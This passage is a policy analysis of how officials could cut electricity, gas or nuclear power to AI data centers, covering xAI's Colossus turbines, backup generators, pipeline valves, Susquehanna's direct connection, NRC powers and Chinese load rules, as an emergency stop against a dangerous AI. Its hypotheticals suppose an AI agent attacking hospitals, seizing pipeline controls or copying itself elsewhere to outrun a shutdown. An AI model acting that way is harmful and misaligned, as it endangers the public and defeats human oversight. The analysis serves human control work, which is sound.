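The best-known example of on-site power is in the Memphis area, where xAI, now called SpaceXAI, built its Colossus data centers faster than the local grid could supply them. Buntz reports that the company trucked in gas generators mounted on semitrailers. When fully operational, Colossus and two other xAI sites nearby will need nearly 2 GW, according to an Atlantic article in the AI Incident Database.

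According to Jacobs in *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*, the initial set of turbines grew to 35. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which campaigned against them, put their combined capacity at about 420 MW, around a fifth of what the three sites will need.

xAI did not wait for permits, because a local rule let generators run for up to 364 days without one. The company treated its turbines as "non-road engines", a category meant for temporary or movable generators. The Law Center argued that this was the wrong category for large gas turbines and that xAI was breaking air pollution law. In July 2025, the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines, with a capacity of about 247 MW.

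The EPA's updated rule of January 2026 contradicted xAI's reading. Temporary turbines must now meet the same federal Clean Air Act requirements as those in a permanent power plant, and Jacobs reports that local permits alone are no longer enough. In September, however, Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reported that dozens of temporary turbines were still powering the company's expansion while the fights over permits and pollution continued.

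An official who wanted to stop Colossus would therefore have to deal with xAI as well as the two utilities that supply it. The health department could withdraw a permit, but only through a legal process that xAI could contest.

Fines would not stop the turbines quickly either. The maximum federal penalty in 2025 was about $124,000 a day for each violation. If the EPA treated each of the 35 turbines as a separate violation, the fine would be about $4.3 million a day, a tenth of what a gigawatt campus could earn by renting out its processors at the prices assumed earlier.

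### When data centers have lost the grid

Colgan and colleagues list backup power among the reasons an order to cut the electricity could fail. They cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after losing their grid connection. They do not name the events in their summary, but both are probably among the three mass transfers in Northern Virginia described earlier.

In July 2024, 60 data centers switched to backup generators (Quartz, 2026). About 40 did so in February 2025 (The Wall Street Journal, *A New Threat to Power Grids*, 2026). The July 2026 transfer was more than twice the size of either.

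Power Magazine describes the July 2026 event as a clean success from the data centers' perspective, because their equipment worked exactly as configured. This is good evidence that batteries and generators work at the scale of several gigawatts. It is weaker evidence of how long they can run, because the July 2026 transfer lasted about half an hour and the July 2024 one a matter of hours, and a normal fuel tank lasts much longer than either.

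After a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025, data centers there ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's personal newsletter, *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites Virginia's environmental regulator. Running on backup for that long normally requires fuel deliveries.

On-site power plants can fail too. In July 2026, an off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel until they came back, Axios reports. An emergency stop at a site like that would have to cut both power sources.

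Nobody was trying to stop the computers in any of these cases. Fuel trucks could make deliveries, the staff were cooperating with the utility, and in the mass transfers the grid was available again almost immediately. A government that cut the power on purpose could block fuel deliveries. These events therefore give a minimum for how long backup power can last when nobody interferes, but they don't show how long it would last if a government were trying to shut the data center down.

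### What the Senate's energy bill would change

In November 2026, the Senate approved a preliminary version of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Its aims include removing obstacles to permits, transmission lines and connections for new power plants, according to Heatmap's *Public Power Advocates Have Learned From Past Failures*.

The self-supply provisions have drawn the strongest criticism. Hyman and Tilles, in *Will the Senate's BAAJA Bill Let AI Giants Outmuscle Utilities?*, describe the bill as a legislative roadmap for new power generation at data centers. They write that it would make it harder for state attorneys general and tribal authorities to block new transmission lines and gas pipelines, and would let companies ignore existing air and water pollution rules. They expect data centers to add 40 to 50 GW of gas-fired generation. Their column is a hostile opinion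 piece, so the claim about pollution rules in particular may overstate what the bill does.

Other provisions would stop utilities from passing the cost of data center infrastructure on to other customers. In *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*, MacCarthy and Klaus support such mandatory rules but list several problems that Congress has not settled, including how to regulate data centers that generate their own electricity and stay connected to the grid. An emergency grid cut would be least effective at those sites, and none of these accounts mentions any authority to shut off the generators.

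If Hyman and Tilles are right about the bill, it would also weaken states' current tools. New Mexico's refusal of a pipeline shows how much influence a state can have before a site opens. But the House could change or reject the bill, and little time is left before the current Congress ends.

### Could officials make the cut work again?

Officials could try to block diesel deliveries, which arrive by road. A gigawatt campus running on diesel needs so many tankers that a roadblock would quickly affect it, and a governor with broad emergency powers could probably order one. A roadblock would do little against a building that has 32 hours of fuel and can stretch it by shutting down nine-tenths of its load. It would have no effect on turbines that run on pipeline gas, which officials would have to cut off at the pipeline.

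Air permits currently do little to stop a data center from running on its backup generators. Federal rules let an emergency generator run without a time limit during an emergency, and losing power from the local utility counts as one, so a government that cut the power would be giving the owner permission to run the diesels. Many state permits cap the total hours in a year, but a site that had used few of them could run for days before reaching the cap. The EPA can order a polluter to stop immediately if the pollution itself endangers public health, but that power is poorly suited to a case where the danger comes from the AI.

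Regulators could fix this by requiring in new permits that the generators stay off while a named official's shutdown order for the site is in force. An owner who ran them anyway would be breaking a clear rule, and the fuel supplier would have a good reason to refuse the next delivery.

Connection terms could require more, because a data center waiting for grid power has a strong reason to accept them. The most useful term would require the lockable switch between the generators and the computers, suggested earlier for power contracts. This would be hard to install in many designs, because each generator feeds its own group of computers through its own switch, and no single switch can disconnect them all. A crew that took five minutes per generator would need more than three hours to disconnect a 100 MW building with 40 generators, and almost 20 hours for a site with 238.

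A better design would link the generators' stop controls. The US standard for emergency power systems already requires a manual stop outside each generator's room. A utility could require new sites to wire these stops into one locked box at the fence, and keep the key itself.

Another option is to replace the diesel generators with batteries that last for several hours. Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun (2026) warn in *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use* that overlooked diesel backup could mean more pollution and noise for people living nearby. They work for a battery company and have a commercial interest in this option, but batteries would also help with an emergency stop. A 100 MW building with 400 MWh of batteries would run for four hours after a cut. Trucks could not refill the batteries, so the computers would then stop unless the site had other generation.

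None of these connection terms would apply to an off-grid site, because it has no utility connection. The state would have to act through its air, land and building permits, mostly before the site opened.

The threat of a power cut can also push companies to supply their own electricity. The Mississippi utility Entergy told Amazon that it would have to start taking the company's data centers off the grid at peak times to supply other customers, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*. Amazon responded by rewiring the sites, as the title indicates. A government that announced a plan to cut power to AI data centers should expect some owners to respond similarly, so it would do better to settle the rules for generators before the announcement.

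### Why operators want their own power

Operators have good reasons for on-site power that are unrelated to resisting a government. Blackouts happen every year, while nobody has yet needed to cut power to a dangerous AI system. The same buildings may run software for hospitals, emergency call centers and banks. If someone outside could lock the generators, they might do so by mistake during a storm.

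On-site plants also let a company open a data center without waiting years for a grid connection, and they can spare other customers the cost of new lines. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need. Buntz reports that they also promised to coordinate with grid operators to provide backup generation in emergencies. DOE has been ordering that backup generators be kept ready for grid emergencies, and says some ran in Florida in February. Federal policy is encouraging the equipment that would keep data centers running after an emergency cut.

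The argument about hospitals is the strongest, because removing backup power from a whole data center to guard against one AI system could lead to deaths in the next ordinary blackout. It applies much less to the AI processors, which an operator could put on separate circuits, with generators that the utility can lock out, while leaving the rest of the building's backup alone. This would be cheap to design into a new building and expensive to add to an old one. Microsoft's Atlanta site has no generators for its AI processors, which suggests that at least some companies could accept this arrangement.

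## Could the gas supply to on-site turbines be cut instead?

A campus that generates its own electricity from pipeline gas can keep running after its grid breaker is opened or its roads are blocked. Closing a valve on the pipe could cut off the gas, and a company other than the data center's owner usually controls at least one valve.

One pipeline can supply a very large campus. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Transfer to Supply Natural Gas to AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) reports that the Oasis Pipeline will bring up to 450 billion British thermal units of gas a day to a CloudBurst campus outside San Marcos. Typical turbines would generate about 2 GW from that much gas. Generating the same power from diesel would take 400 tankers a day.

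### Who controls the valve?

| How the gas arrives | Who usually operates the valve | Who regulates the service |
|---|---|---|
| A lateral (branch pipe) from an interstate pipeline | The pipeline company | FERC |
| A pipeline that stays within one state | The pipeline company | A state agency, which in Texas is the Railroad Commission |
| The local gas utility's mains | The gas utility | Usually the state utility commission, or the city if it owns the utility |

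The Railroad Commission of Texas regulates oil and gas. The federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) sets minimum safety rules for all three routes, though state inspectors enforce many of those rules on pipelines within their states.

A lateral normally has a valve where it leaves the main line and another at the meter station near the customer. Even if the data center company owns the lateral, the pipeline company controls the valve on the main line, much as an electric utility controls the breakers outside a customer's substation. Operators can close many large valves remotely from a control room. A crew has to close the others and can lock them shut.

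Losing a big customer disrupts a gas network less than it disrupts an electric grid. Gas pressure rises over minutes or hours, so the operator has time to slow the compressors.

Closing the wrong valve can cut off gas to other customers. In December 2020, vandals closed valves around Aspen, Colorado, and cut off gas to about 3,500 customers. Restoring service took days because workers had to visit each building, shut off its supply, and later relight its appliances. If a campus shares a local main with homes, the crew should close the valve on the campus's own branch.

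### Laws written for fuel shortages

The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 lets the President declare a natural gas supply emergency only if a severe shortage, existing or imminent, endangers the supply for high-priority uses. These include homes, small businesses, and any use whose loss the President decides would endanger life, health or property. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the President can extend it.

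During the emergency, the President can allocate gas to high-priority users. An allocation order overrides conflicting state programs, and federal law gives companies that obey it a defense against lawsuits for breach of contract. A utility obeying a section 202(c) order has no such defense. The Energy Secretary can exercise most of these powers, but only the President can declare the emergency.

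An AI agent attacking hospitals does not create a gas shortage, so the Act would not apply. The Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Available to the President* (1982) concluded that even in an oil shortage, the President probably could not use the allocation power unless gas was short too.

Two other laws from 1978 let the President forbid a plant to burn gas. One of them, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, allows this only during a gas shortage, and only for plants that can burn petroleum products instead and will have them available. An AI campus under such an order could switch its turbines to oil and keep computing.

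The Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act is the closest federal law to an emergency stop for on-site turbines. Under the text on FindLaw, the President may forbid any power plant or "major fuel-burning installation" to use gas, petroleum or both as its primary energy source. The definition in OpenJurist's *42 USC 8302* covers a stationary gas turbine that can burn at least 100 million Btu an hour. A turbine of about 10 MW reaches that level, so the 30 MW units in the earlier example would qualify. An owner of turbines on trailers might argue that they aren't stationary.

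This power requires a "severe energy supply interruption", which the U.S. Code defines as a national energy shortage with a serious effect on safety or the economy. The causes can include sabotage and terrorism. The President might therefore have grounds to act if an AI agent disabled pipelines or refineries across the country, but not if it attacked hospitals. The President must sign the order personally and report it to Congress within five days. The order lasts no more than 90 days unless the President extends it, and Congress can review the extension.

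### FERC and the pipeline-safety agency

FERC's powers over interstate pipelines mostly serve to keep gas flowing. The Justice Department memo describes FERC's authority to make a gas company extend its facilities to supply local distributors. A pipeline company also needs FERC's permission to abandon a service. FERC-approved tariffs let pipelines restrict deliveries when pressure or safety is at risk, but neither condition would apply to a pipeline running normally.

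PHMSA can act much faster. Under the procedures in its *Pipeline Safety* (2019), emergency orders can take effect without notice or a hearing. An order requires an "imminent hazard", meaning a condition relating to pipeline facilities likely to cause death, serious injury or major damage before a formal proceeding could finish.

An AI agent that had taken over a pipeline's controls would fit this definition. PHMSA could then tell the operator to shut the affected section or run it by hand, but only as far as necessary to remove the hazard. PHMSA could not necessarily cut off gas to the campus where the agent was running, because the campus might be on a different pipeline.

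If an AI were attacking hospitals, the government could try a corrective action order, which PHMSA can issue when operating a pipeline "is or would be" hazardous to life. Officials might argue that the pipeline is hazardous because its gas powers the attack. PHMSA must weigh factors that include the pipe's age, materials, pressure and surroundings. It may also consider other factors it finds appropriate, but a court would probably read that to mean other facts about the pipeline.

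PHMSA's rules would still be a useful model for an AI law. Before 2005, the Department of Transportation needed a court order to stop a dangerous shipment, and it could rarely get one before the shipment arrived. Congress responded by letting the department act first and hear objections afterwards. Pipeline emergency orders work the same way. If an operator objects and PHMSA does not rule within 30 days, the order lapses unless the agency finds in writing that the hazard remains.

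### Orders against the turbines

The EPA could act against the turbines without involving the pipeline. The U.S. Code's *Emergency powers* section on air pollution lets it sue when a pollution source presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health or welfare. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the EPA can issue an order itself after consulting state and local authorities. According to PolicyRisk, the order takes effect immediately and can last 60 days, or longer if the EPA goes to court within that time.

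The government could argue that the law applies when the *source* presents the danger, and that a turbine powering an attack on hospitals is a pollution source that is helping to cause one. But EPA's *Guidance on Section 303 of the Clean Air Act* (1999) describes the danger as one caused by emissions of air pollutants, and a judge would probably agree. The EPA would have a much better case if it could show that the exhaust itself was making people nearby seriously ill. The law also covers moving sources, so putting the turbines on trailers would not avoid it.

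Lawsuits over permits are far too slow to serve as an emergency stop. In April 2026, the NAACP (2026) sued xAI, alleging that 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, lacked permits. By July, state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, according to Gaffney.

A governor may have the best legal route to cutting off the gas. The Texas Disaster Act's power over combustible materials, which a governor might use to stop diesel deliveries, should cover pipeline gas too. An order to the Oasis Pipeline, which runs within Texas, would be fairly secure legally if Texans were in danger. An interstate pipeline might refuse, arguing that only FERC can regulate its deliveries.

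### Firm gas, interruptible gas and the 2021 freeze

A customer with a firm contract reserves space in the pipeline and pays for it every month, whether or not it uses the gas. Interruptible service costs less because the pipeline operator can stop it when firm customers need the space. A company that depends on its turbines would normally want firm service, while one that runs them only at busy times might accept interruptible service.

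Neither contract would normally let a pipeline cut off a customer because of what its computers were doing. But gas contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops deliveries to obey a government order, so a pipeline company would have some protection as long as the order was lawful.

When gas runs short, state rules or the utility's plan determine who loses it first. In Texas, the Railroad Commission gives top priority to firm deliveries for homes and other human needs, then to firm deliveries for electric generation. Industrial customers come next, but only for the gas they need to prevent injuries or damage. In many other places, power plants rank lower, partly because they buy interruptible service.

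Generators moved up the Texas list because of the February 2021 freeze. A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC attributed about 31% of the generator outages and failures across the region to fuel problems, mostly with gas supply, and about 44% to frozen equipment at the plants. Some blackouts also cut power to gas facilities, which further reduced the gas supply to power plants. Hart Energy reports that Texas later required electric utilities to prioritize critical gas facilities during energy emergencies.

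Texas's priorities for gas curtailment dated from 1973. UT Law CLE's *Resiliency/Curtailment Priorities between Gas Utilities and Electric Utilities* lists them with interruptible customers last and a question mark for power plants. On February 12, 2021, the Texas Railroad Commission held an emergency meeting and moved generators that served human needs customers to second place. BIC Magazine's *Texas Railroad Commission issues emergency order* notes that large industrial users fell to fourth and fifth.

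To make the change permanent, the commission proposed a new rule in November 2021, adopted it the following April, and put it into effect on September 1, 2022, more than 18 months after the emergency order. A state could move AI campuses to the bottom of its gas priority list in a day during a shortage, but a permanent rule would probably take a year or more.

The new Texas ranking could protect an AI campus. The emergency order favored only generators that served human needs customers, which would have excluded turbines powering AI processors. The permanent rule refers to "electric generation facilities" without that restriction. A campus plant registered with ERCOT could claim second place in the ranking, while an unregistered one might count as industrial. On a mild day, the ranking would make no difference because the gas utility could supply everyone.

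### How long would the turbines keep running?

After the valve closes, the turbines burn the gas left in the pipe until the pressure is too low for them:

minutes = (pipe volume × usable pressure drop) / gas burned per minute

Suppose the pipe is 16 inches wide, the gas in it starts at 55 atmospheres, and the turbines stop when the pressure falls to 35. Each mile of pipe has a volume of about 190 cubic meters, so the 20-atmosphere drop releases about 3,800 cubic meters of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure. Ten turbines producing a total of 300 MW burn about 1,400 cubic meters a minute, so each mile of pipe would keep them running for a little under three minutes.

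The second column of times assumes the owner shuts down everything except one AI system and runs a single turbine at 10 MW. That turbine would burn about 67 cubic meters of gas a minute, allowing for turbines being less efficient at low output.

| Where the valve closes | 300 MW running | 10 MW running |
|---|---|---|
| At the fence, with 200 meters of pipe inside | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |
| One mile away | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
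| Ten miles away | 27 minutes | 9 hours |

The real times would be up to a fifth longer because gas at high pressure is denser than this simple formula assumes. An on-site compressor could extend them further by continuing to draw gas from the pipe after the pressure falls below 35 atmospheres.

Stored gas would also help the owner. A trailer of liquefied natural gas holds roughly 23,000 cubic meters, enough to run all ten turbines for 16 minutes or the single one for almost six hours. Generating the full 300 MW would take about 90 trailers a day, but generating the 10 MW would take only four or five.

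Some turbines are dual-fuel, meaning they can burn diesel as well as gas, and many of these can switch without stopping. With a million liters of diesel, they could supply 300 MW for about 12 hours or 10 MW for about ten days. Most gas engines and fuel cells cannot switch to diesel, but a campus that uses them may have separate diesel generators.

### Is gas a stronger lever than electricity?

Cutting gas is usually a weaker option than cutting grid power. Most large AI campuses take much of their power from the grid, and closing a gas valve would make them draw more from it, up to the limit of their connection. Federal law also offers less support for cutting gas. An Energy Secretary could at least try to use the "other causes" wording in section 202(c) to cut grid power, while the federal gas powers depend on a shortage or a danger from the pipeline itself.

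At an off-grid campus, gas is the only supply that outsiders can shut off quickly. Closing a valve at the fence could stop the turbines in less than a minute if they have no other fuel. Officials planning for such a site should find out whether its turbines are dual-fuel and who holds the key to the valve.

A campus with both a grid connection and turbines must lose grid power and gas at the same time. If the utility opens its breaker first, the site can shed load and stabilize on its turbines before the gas stops. If the pipeline company acts first, staff may notice the falling pressure and start the diesel generators while the site still has grid power. The two companies should therefore agree on a time, with the pipeline company allowing for the minutes it takes the pipe to empty.

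## Who can stop a nuclear plant that supplies a data center?

Closing a valve can stop a campus that runs on pipeline gas, because the campus needs a constant supply of fuel. A nuclear reactor runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, so stopping the plant would require shutting down the reactor itself. But most data centers that technology companies describe as nuclear-powered would keep running if that happened.

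### Three arrangements that sound alike

| Arrangement | Example | If the reactor stops | Who can cut off the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract for power delivered over the grid | Amazon and the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland | The data center keeps running | The data center's utility |
| A data center beside the plant, served through the grid | Amazon's campus at the Susquehanna plant, under its 2025 deal | The data center keeps running | The utility that delivers the power |
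| A direct connection behind the plant's meter | The same campus, under its original deal | The data center loses its supply, unless another source takes over | The plant's owner |

The first arrangement is the most common. On October 1, 2026, Constellation, the largest US owner of nuclear plants, announced that Amazon would buy 690 MW from Calvert Cliffs for 20 years. All of the plant's electricity will keep going to the PJM grid, and the agreement supports Amazon's operations across PJM's 13 states. Shutting the plant would remove about 1,790 MW from the supply shared by everyone on that grid, but Amazon's computers would stay on.

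Google's deal with Constellation five days later is even harder to trace to a reactor. *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that upgrades at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey will provide 890 MW, starting as early as 2028. A separate 15-year agreement covers another 2,700 MW. Google describes the larger agreement as "not tied to a specific generation source" (ZeroHedge, *Google Plugs Into Constellation’s Nuclear Reactors*, 2026), so an official would have no particular reactor to shut down.

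Microsoft's agreement to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Google's agreement to restart Duane Arnold in Iowa are also contracts for power delivered over the grid. Reactors shut down for about a month at a time to refuel, and the customers' data centers keep running during the shutdown.

### Susquehanna's direct connection

The best-known direct connection between a nuclear plant and a data center is at Susquehanna, a plant in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, with two reactors of 1,260 MW each. Talen Energy owns most of the plant and sold the neighboring data center campus to Amazon. In 2023, FERC accepted an agreement that let the plant supply up to 150 MW from each reactor directly to the campus. The local utility, PPL Electric, could not cut off the campus in the usual way, because its lines ended on the other side of the plant from the campus.

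The agreement required equipment that would disconnect the data center if the plant stopped generating. In November 2023, one reactor had an unplanned outage, and the data center drew power from the grid for several hours. The plant's owners had intended the data center to switch to the other reactor. They paid PPL for the power and changed the design. They explained in the proceeding behind FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) that if generation fails now, redundant signals open an isolation breaker, which cuts the data center off from the grid.

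So even with a direct connection, stopping a reactor would not necessarily have stopped the computers. The isolation breaker is more useful because it sits on the path to the data center. If staff can also open it by hand, they could cut off the campus while both reactors keep running.

### What FERC decided

In June 2024, PJM asked FERC to approve an increase in the direct supply from 300 MW to 480 MW. The plant's owners eventually wanted 960 MW. Two other utility companies, Exelon and AEP, objected that the data center would benefit from the grid without paying for it. They estimated that this would cost other customers up to $140 million a year. The plant's owners replied that this figure was what PPL would have charged if it had served the data center.

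FERC rejected the change 2–1 on November 1, 2024. The majority found that PJM had not shown why this plant needed nonstandard contract terms. Chairman Willie Phillips dissented, calling the decision a step backward for reliability and national security. FERC upheld its rejection in April 2025, again 2–1, according to Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again* (2025).

The rejected terms would have made an emergency stop easier. They would have banned equipment that automatically switched the data center to the second reactor, and required PJM's permission before the plant made that switch. They would also have given PJM contact details for whoever operated the data center's own power lines. PPL supported the changes, warning that under the old agreement a reactor failure could leave a large load drawing power from PPL's lines without notice.

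In June 2025, Talen and Amazon agreed to stop using the direct connection. Talen would sell Amazon up to 1,920 MW. The plant would send its output to the grid, and PPL would deliver the power to the data centers. Talen said this arrangement did not need FERC's approval, according to Utility Dive. Power Magazine reports that the 300 MW direct supply would continue until Talen and PPL reconfigured the connection during a refueling outage in spring 2026.

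If that work went to plan, PPL can now use its own breakers to cut off the campus, and stopping the reactors would not turn off the computers. An official should confirm this with PPL before an emergency, because the answer determines whom to call.

Direct connections between power plants and data centers may return elsewhere. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers beside power plants. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) set terms for three kinds of transmission service these data centers can use. Under two of them, the customer limits how much power it takes from the grid. Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* notes that these limits must be enforceable.

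For example, a 500 MW campus might take 400 MW directly from a reactor and reserve 100 MW from the grid. Stopping the reactor would leave the campus with 100 MW, which is plenty to run a single dangerous AI system, so officials would have to cut both supplies.

Talen itself now prefers grid-connected sites. Its chief executive, Mark McFarland, said in August that they were more reliable and cheaper than any behind-the-meter arrangement (Talen Energy, 2026).

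### What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States and can order one to shut down. Normally the owner can ask for a hearing before an order takes effect. But the NRC can make an order effective immediately if it finds that "the public health, safety, or interest so requires", or that the owner broke the rules willfully. The owner can still ask for a hearing, and for the order to be lifted in the meantime on the grounds that it rests on mere suspicion or error.

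The NRC can act quickly in an emergency at a particular plant because a 1980 reorganization, prompted by the Three Mile Island accident, lets the chairman act alone.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also contains two more drastic powers:

- **Section 108** lets the NRC suspend licenses, or order the government to enter and operate a plant, when this is necessary for the common defense and security. Congress must first declare a war or a national emergency. A presidential declaration is not enough.
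- **Section 186** covers the revocation of licenses. In cases of extreme importance to national defense or public safety, it lets the NRC enter and operate a plant before holding a hearing. The government must pay the owner fair compensation.

Under either authority, government staff could run the plant and open the breaker that feeds a directly connected data center. The government seems never to have used either one against a commercial reactor.

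### Is a dangerous customer a lawful reason?

Suppose an AI agent is attacking hospitals from a campus connected directly to a reactor, and the reactor is running normally. The NRC's lawyers could point out that the Act lets the agency issue orders "to minimize danger to life or property", and that the reactor is powering an attack that endangers lives.

The argument would probably fail, because that phrase describes the NRC's power over the possession and use of nuclear material. In 1969, a federal appeals court held that the NRC's predecessor could not consider the damage a plant's warm water might do to the Connecticut River, because Congress had made the agency responsible only for radiation hazards. Harm from a customer's computers is even less related to radiation than harm from the plant's own cooling water.

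Courts have also narrowly read the broader-sounding phrase "common defense and security." In a 1968 case about whether a Florida plant had to be able to withstand an enemy attack, another appeals court linked the phrase to military needs for nuclear material and to keeping material and secrets out of the wrong hands. Under that reading, an AI agent trying to steal reactor fuel would threaten the common defense and security, but one shutting down hospitals probably would not.

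The NRC would have a much stronger basis for acting if the agent threatened the plant. An agent that broke into the reactor's control systems would be a nuclear safety problem wherever it was running. An agent on a directly connected campus could also disturb the plant's electrical equipment by making the computers' power demand swing sharply. The NRC could then order the owner to disconnect the campus to protect the reactor, and the disconnection would also stop the agent.

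### Peach Bottom, 1987

The NRC has previously ordered an immediate reactor shutdown. In March 1987, it learned that control room operators at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, had been sleeping on duty. About a week later, on March 31, it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down the plant's one running reactor and not restart the other, which was already off for refueling. The order gave the company about a day and a half to bring the running reactor to a cold, stable state.

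The NRC wanted to see new management and retrained operators before the reactors restarted. The first restarted in spring 1989 and the second late that year.

In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours after finding an error in the calculations of how their pipes would withstand an earthquake.

Both cases show that the NRC can shut down a working plant within days. But the danger in each came from the plant itself, so neither shows that the NRC could do the same in an AI emergency. The NRC also allowed time for an orderly shutdown, while an AI agent might need only minutes to copy itself elsewhere.

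### What happens when a reactor stops

Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds by pressing a button that drives control rods into the core, where they absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction. The turbine soon loses its steam and disconnects from the grid. A data center connected directly to the plant would then switch to its batteries and diesel generators, if it had them.

The reactor still produces heat, because the radioactive material left by the chain reaction continues to decay. A standard approximation gives this decay heat as a share of the reactor's full heat output:

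share = 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

Here t is the number of seconds since the shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor ran beforehand. Each Susquehanna reactor produces about 4,000 MW of heat to make its 1,260 MW of electricity. After a year of running at full power, the formula gives:

| Time after shutdown | Share of full heat | Heat from one reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 255 MW |
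| 1 hour | 1.1% | 43 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 19 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 10 MW |

A day after shutdown, the heat still produced by the reactor core could boil away about 30 tonnes of water an hour. Pumps have to keep cooling the core, and they normally run on electricity from the grid. If the grid supply fails, the plant uses emergency diesel generators, with batteries for its most important instruments and controls.

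The Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 shows what can happen if all of these fail. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically within seconds of the earthquake. The earthquake also cut off the plant's grid power, and the tsunami then flooded most of the generators. All three cores melted over the next few days.

This rules out one way of stopping a directly connected data center. PPL could have opened the lines between the Susquehanna plant and the grid, and the reactors would probably have shut down. Exelon and AEP told FERC that nuclear plants cannot operate without outside electricity or run as an island. But opening those lines would also have cut off the plant's normal power for cooling just when the plant needed it, so a utility should never do this to stop a customer's computers.

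### Open the line to the data center instead

With a direct connection like Susquehanna's, opening the breaker on the line to the data center would be much safer than stopping the reactors. The reactors would keep running and send the campus's 300 MW to the grid, over lines that carried the plant's full output before the data center arrived. Stopping both reactors would cut off the campus but also take more than 2,000 MW from other customers. A reactor can also take a day or more to restart, while staff can close a breaker in seconds.

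At Susquehanna, the plant's owners installed the equipment that disconnects the data center, so their staff would probably have had to open the breaker. Whoever opens it, the plant's control room should know beforehand, because operators must be ready for a sudden change in the plant's electrical load.

An official would still need legal authority to order this. Using Section 202(c) while the grid is healthy would raise the same objections as at any other data center. A governor may have a better chance. Pennsylvania's emergency law lets the governor take over private property, which could include the breaker, to cope with a disaster.

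Federal law stops states from regulating radiation safety, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 1983 that they keep their traditional authority over electricity, including whether a new plant is needed and what it charges. A governor's order to shut down the reactor would invite a challenge that the state is regulating radiation safety. An order to disconnect the line to one customer would be much easier to defend, so the governor's lawyers should write the order to cover only the breaker on that line.

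### Reactors built for data centers

No reactor built specifically for a data center appears to be powering a commercial one yet, but several companies plan to build them. Fermi America applied to the NRC in 2025 to build four large reactors for a campus near Amarillo, Texas. Aalo Atomics is developing small reactors for data centers, starting with a test reactor in Idaho, which falls under the Department of Energy's authority and not NRC licensing. The Energy Secretary might therefore have more direct control over that reactor than over any commercial plant.

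At an off-grid campus with its own reactor, one company might run both the reactor and the data center. When states review the site, they could require the lockable switch suggested earlier for generators, with a key held by someone independent of that company. The NRC probably could not require this just to guard against dangerous AI, for the same reason it could not order the shutdown.

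## Is the lever stronger in China, Ireland and other countries?

In the United States, cutting off one data center may take the cooperation of a utility, a grid operator and a state government that answer to different people. In some other countries, one government owns the whole grid, so a cutoff should take less coordination. The table compares five countries on who owns the wires, who can order a large customer cut off, on what grounds, and how much on-site power could keep data centers running after a cutoff.

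| Country | Grid owner | Who can order a cut | Grounds | On-site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The state, through three companies | Provincial governments, or the authorities handling a security incident | A shortage, or a public security incident | Backup generators, and some direct lines from wind and solar farms |
| Ireland | The state | EirGrid, the grid operator | Trouble on the grid | Growing, because new sites must match their own demand |
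| United Kingdom | Private companies, with a state-owned grid operator | Ministers | A threat to electricity supplies, or serious danger to the public | Mostly backup generators |
| Japan | Regional companies, mostly private | The industry minister | A shortage | Mostly backup generators |
| United Arab Emirates (Abu Dhabi) | Companies the emirate controls | The emirate's leaders, in practice | Little published law | Gas, solar and nuclear power planned for the largest campus |

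### How China cuts off a customer

Two companies owned by the central government, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run most of China's grid. The regional government of Inner Mongolia owns Inner Mongolia Power, which serves the western part of the region. The companies' staff disconnect customers, but provincial governments usually decide who loses power.

The rules are in NDRC's *电力负荷管理办法（2023 年版）* (2023), whose title means Measures for Managing Electricity Load. The NDRC, or National Development and Reform Commission, is the central government's planning agency. Planned rationing, which the Measures call "orderly electricity use", works like this:

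1. Each province draws up a yearly plan with its grid company. City and county officials choose the customers and decide how much each must give up.
2. The plan must cover at least 30% of the province's record demand, in six steps of 5%.
3. Officials and grid companies hold a drill before every summer and every winter.
4. If a shortage is coming, and extra generation, trading and paid demand response can't close the gap, the province starts the plan. The grid company tells customers at least a day ahead.
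5. If a customer exceeds its quota, the grid company can reduce its load remotely. In serious cases that could endanger the grid, the company can cut the customer off after reporting to the government.

A province with a record demand of 100 GW therefore has to arrange 30 GW of cuts in advance, about what two dozen campuses the size of New Carlisle would draw.

The remote control in the last step uses a load management system that the NDRC is gradually extending to every customer connected at 10,000 volts or more, which includes any large data center. The grid companies pay for the devices, and customers may not tamper with the wiring. Once a site is on the system, a dispatcher could reduce its power without asking its staff. A customer's "security load", the minimum it needs to prevent injuries or serious damage, has to stay off the system. A data center might claim that its cooling pumps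 qualify, but it would struggle to claim the same for its processors.

The Measures also require backup generators to run during a shortage whenever the dispatcher asks. Like the American orders on backup power, this requirement would help keep the computers on.

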